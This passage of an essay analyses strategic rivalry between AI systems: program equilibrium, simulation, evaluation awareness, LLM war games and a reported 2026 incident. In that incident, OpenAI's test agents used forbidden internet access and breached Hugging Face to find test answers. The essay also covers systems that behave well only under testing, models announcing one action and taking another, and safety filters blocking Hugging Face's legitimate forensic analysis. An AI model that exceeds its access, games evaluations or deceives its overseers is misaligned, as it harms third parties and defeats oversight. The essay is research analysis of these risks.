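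Programs that compare code are also brittle. Cooper and colleagues point out that two slightly different versions of the same cooperative program would not cooperate with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's, which makes the proof look circular. But it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network.

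Programs could instead simulate each other, but if each always simulated the other before acting, neither would ever finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a solution: a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If this probability is 5%, two such programs finish after 19 nested simulations on average, and both cooperate. In the first-strike example, a program that always struck would get only 4.4 against this one, while a program that held back would get 10. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to more than two players. They also show that programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

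In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a game in which the players together watch a simulation of their situation, and the simulated players can do the same in turn. They prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. Two AI systems that met only once could therefore get some of the benefits of repeated interaction.

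Rivals may know only part of each other's code, or only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for what the other might be. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when they had more information about each other. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs became more common over time.

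Language models may make it practical to read a rival's code without formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a cooperative opponent. The best model was right 88% of the time, and newer ones would probably do better. The models were less accurate with programs that made random choices.

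### Whether the simulated agent can tell

A simulation is useful only if the simulated agent behaves as it would in reality. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that this could fail if the other side supplies false code or changes the code after sharing it, or if the agent recognises the simulation.

If the leader always recognised simulations, it could choose not to attack in them and then attack in reality. A laggard that knew this would not simulate the leader, so the game would be simultaneous again. A laggard that trusted the simulation would see a peaceful leader, go without a defence and lose its power.

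Simulation can hurt the laggard even if the leader doesn't recognise every simulation. Suppose simulating reduces the laggard's payoff by 0.5, and the leader recognises one simulation in five and hides its plan to attack when it does. In equilibrium, the leader attacks 48% of the time and the probability of takeover is 19%. The laggard's payoff is 6.85, less than if it could not simulate. Simulation benefits the laggard only if the leader misses more than six simulations in seven, the same threshold as for the free detector.

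*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same assumption in a model of safety testing. A company tests an AI system 1,000 times and, if it behaves well every time, uses it 10,000 times. The system may have goals that reward it for misbehaving in real use. If such a system can always tell a test from real use, it behaves well in every test, and the company learns nothing about how it will behave in real use.

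If an AI system can never tell tests from real use, its best strategy in the simplest version of the model is to misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks. The tests then have about a 63% chance of catching it. Even if they fail to catch it, they limit it to misbehaving about ten times in real use.

If the system can sometimes tell tests from real use, the result depends on where the clues appear. When real use is likely to contain a clear sign that it is real, the system may do best to behave whenever it is unsure and wait for that sign. Adding more tests then makes no difference. A laggard that simulates the leader many times could have the same problem if something in the real situation is hard to reproduce.

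There is evidence that language models can partly distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between the two in all six models it examined. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results concern safety tests, and a rival might be able to make a simulation of one particular decision more convincing than those tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues expect more capable AI to be better both at building realistic tests and at recognising them, but leave open which ability will improve faster.

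## What automated attackers, defenders and language models have done

The solutions so far assume that players respond correctly to what they know about each other. Experiments suggest that trained programs and language models often don't.

### Defenders that expect a well-informed attacker

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested whether a defender is safest assuming the worst about what its attacker knows. On a simulated network of 50 computers, they trained an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning, in which programs improve by trial and error. The attacker spreads ransomware from a single computer and wins if it controls more than 80% of the network. The defender wins if it removes the attacker or survives until the time limit. At every step, both choose an action without seeing the other's choice.

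The defender sees alerts, some of which are false. It can strengthen a computer in advance or restore it to a clean state. Restoring a computer removes an intruder but lowers the defender's score more than strengthening it does.

Galinkin and colleagues trained an "optimistic" defender against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and a "pessimistic" defender against an attacker that could see everything the defender could. In theory, the extra knowledge helps the attacker. A defender should respond once the alerts make an intrusion likely enough, so an attacker that knows this threshold can keep spreading until its next move might cross it, and then demand its ransom. An attacker that doesn't know it may stop too early or too late.

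After about 3,000 rounds of training, each defender played 500 test games against each kind of attacker. The optimistic defender did better on average against both. The pessimistic defender used 42% of its actions to restore computers, compared with 33% for the optimistic one, and took fewer preventive actions. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic defender overreacted to false alarms because it expected a well-informed attacker.

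This explains why the pessimistic defender did badly against attackers that knew little, but not why it also did worse against the well-informed attacker it had trained for. If it had learned the best reply to that attacker, no other defender could have done better. Instead, it had learned to keep its losses small without finding a way to win, and training it for up to 10,000 rounds made it worse. The "price of pessimism" in this experiment is therefore partly due to the defender's failure to learn the best reply, which a more capable system might avoid.

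The experiment also changes only what the attacker knows about the network, while both sides' moves stay hidden. It therefore provides evidence about misjudging a rival's private information, but little about the order of moves.

Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training, which suggests that practice against an opponent that learns is good preparation. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) also supports this. In that study, attackers learned to use new kinds of attack, and defenders then adapted to them. The adapted defenders let fewer attacks succeed and remained effective against the original scripted attackers. But real attackers may differ more from a defender's practice opponents than simulated attackers differ from each other.

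Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulated a longer contest between one ransomware attacker and many targets. The attacker moves first in every round, and both sides' AI improves over time. An attack succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−attacker's AI level / target's AI level),

which is 63% if the two levels are equal and still 39% if the target's level is twice the attacker's. The attacker's AI usually ended up ahead. Li and Liao think this is probably because their attacker learns from all its targets, while each target learns only from attacks on itself. The result is therefore largely built into the model, and targets that shared what they learned might do much better. The same would apply to a leader with several rivals, if it attacked them one after another.

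### Whether language models can randomise

Many of the equilibria in earlier sections require a player to choose at random with exact probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that language models struggle to do this.

One of its tests is a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes. The model wins $1.50 if both players pick heads and $1.00 if both pick tails. If the two don't match, it loses $1.50 if it picked heads and $1.00 if it picked tails. In equilibrium, the model should pick heads only 40% of the time, because at 50% its opponent would do better by always picking tails. (The solution is arithmetic on the test's payoffs.)

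The models' answers to this game diverged. When the prompt described nearly the same problem as a choice between making a luxury product and an affordable one, the models were less likely to look for the equilibrium. They tried to work out what the rival would think they were thinking, and their choices became erratic.

An inability to randomise isn't always harmful. In the running example, the laggard should defend six times in seven and the leader should hold back about three times in four. If each always took its more likely action, there would be no attacks and the laggard would always have a defence. The danger arises when the laggard sometimes goes undefended in a pattern the leader can predict. A system that can run code can easily avoid this by drawing a random number and acting on it.

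### Information that does not reach the choice

In the theory, a player that learns something about its rival changes its probabilities, which in turn change its choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined these steps separately in three classes of games with incomplete information. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified the opponent's strategy, and even the Nash equilibrium, much more accurately than the models did when asked.

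The models therefore had useful information that they didn't report. They also had trouble keeping it stable over a long game and using it to choose an action. Some of their choices depended on irrelevant details, such as the letter that labelled an action. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

This makes it risky to infer what a system knows from how it plays. A laggard might fail to defend because it didn't notice the signs of an attack, or because it noticed them but they had no effect on its decision. Better warning would help only in the first case.

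To test the effect of observation directly, researchers would give a model the same payoffs twice, once with the rival's move hidden and once with it visible. Researchers have begun to use both formats, but the prompts need careful wording. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), a prompt for a game with hidden moves tells the model to pick a row and that another player will "then" pick a column. A model that took "then" to mean that the other player could see its choice would be solving the wrong game. A bare game tree can lead to the same mistake. The prompt for the sequential game adds that the second player will choose "based on your decision", but that game also has a different number of actions, so comparing the two prompts would not isolate the effect of observation.

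*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes varying the order of moves in several classic games. In theory, letting the second player see the first move should make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma but should secure cooperation in a stag hunt, as in the first-strike examples. In matching pennies, the second player should then win every time. A model that changed its play in the same way in all three games would be reacting to the format rather than the information.

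### First strikes between language models

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) put language models in a repeated security dilemma, in which all sides gain from restraint but each can strike first. In the basic version, two models play an undisclosed number of rounds. Some of their written reasoning supported striking as a precaution, as Schelling's householder might, and some supported trying to keep the peace.

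Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that extra rivals make attacking less attractive, but the attacker they consider has to defeat every rival in a single encounter and can choose to defend instead. The result is better evidence of how current models act when they have several rivals than of whether that argument is sound.

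War also became more likely when the number of rounds was fixed. Theory predicts this, since nobody has a reason to protect a cooperative relationship in the last round, and players who see this have less reason to cooperate in the round before. The effects of both changes remained when the researchers left out any one model.

When the models could talk, there were fewer wars in which both sides struck first, and a larger share of the remaining wars had a single aggressor. This may be because talk reassured the peaceful players while aggressors exploited their trust, much as the toughest countries in Baliga and Sjöström's game pretend to be doves.

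### Forecasts and promises in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers, and recorded what each model expected its rival to do. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns.

The two models moved simultaneously. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models picked from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale of up to 1,000 that the models could not see.

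| Model | Forecast within 50 points of the rival's action | Forecast at least 200 points too low | Own action within 50 points of its announcement | Own action at least 50 points above its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 6% | 72% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 8% | 50% | 24% |

The models were therefore fairly good at predicting each other's actions, although the measure is lenient in some cases. Nuclear signalling scores 125 and nuclear posturing 175, for example, so a forecast of one counts as correct if the rival does the other. Each forecast named a single action with high, medium or low confidence, whereas a player that maximises expected utility would need a probability for each action its rival might take.

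The averages hide errors at important moments. When Claude announced mild actions, at the low end of the scale, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range, where nuclear use began, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its rivals could see its announcements and actions from the previous five turns, but according to Payne they did not adapt. This resembles the failure to use information in the smaller games.

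GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a stated deadline, and lost all four it played against other models. In games with deadlines it escalated much further and won six of eight. In one of these, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out, and forecast a conventional attack on turn 19 of 20. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign. A rival's past behaviour predicted its actions poorly once its incentives had changed. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's single encounter, there would be no past behaviour to base a prediction on.

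Some escalation was accidental, because each action at nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen. Accidents happened in 86% of games, including the one just described, where one turned GPT-5.2's campaign into all-out war. Only the model that made the move knew it was an accident, so its rival had to guess afterwards whether the attack was deliberate. Schelling's players, by contrast, knew how likely their rival was to attack by mistake.

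The announcements may not have worked as warnings. One appendix of the paper describes them as a way to communicate within a turn, but another specifies that the rival sees them only on the following turn, along with the action. If the second description is right, an announcement could still build or damage a reputation, but the rival would see it too late to respond before the action.

Payne chose simultaneous moves because he thinks visible moves would reduce a crisis to simple backward induction. Without games that used visible moves, the experiment can't show whether seeing the rival's move would have made these models more peaceful. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern, and that the deadlines may not explain the whole change because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Some scenarios strongly encouraged attack. In one,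 both sides were told that their rival was about to strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. The models were not the most capable available even when Payne published.

### How long it took to trace the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to their test. The incident gives some evidence about how long it takes to notice an automated attack and find out who is responsible. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

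| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detects unusual activity by agents, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
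| 8 July | Agents again gain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
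| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, three days after the compromise ended. Tracing it to OpenAI's agents took until 20 July and depended on both companies' records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. An AI system that deliberately attacked a rival would have good reason to hide such evidence, so attribution could take longer. But a laggard that feared a particular leader would know which rival to investigate.

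A laggard that notices an attack can start a defence without knowing who is attacking, but it can't retaliate until it identifies the attacker. Penalties for failed attacks therefore deter a leader only if the leader expects others to trace the attack to it.

The earliest warning sign came more than six weeks before the breach, but all the early signs were inside OpenAI, where Hugging Face couldn't see them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. People who had investigated a real alarm underestimated it, whereas in the models of warning a defender weighs every alarm correctly.

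Automated defence played a limited part. Software raised the alerts at OpenAI, but people decided what to do about them. The automated review system that OpenAI uses in its products was not active during the tests. OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records and reports that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. A defender may therefore be unable to rely on AI built by others, even if that AI is as capable as the attacker's.

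The speed of the attack made automated analysis more important. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted. Dubach puts it at about four and a half days, with some 17,600 recorded actions, or around 160 an hour on average.

There is less independent evidence on timing than the number of reports suggests. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their review ends before the public disclosure and the attribution. The dates of those two events come from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

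We also can't infer from the incident how long an attack or a defence would take in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because the agents were not trying to disable Hugging Face permanently, and Hugging Face was not an AI system preparing to defend itself against them.
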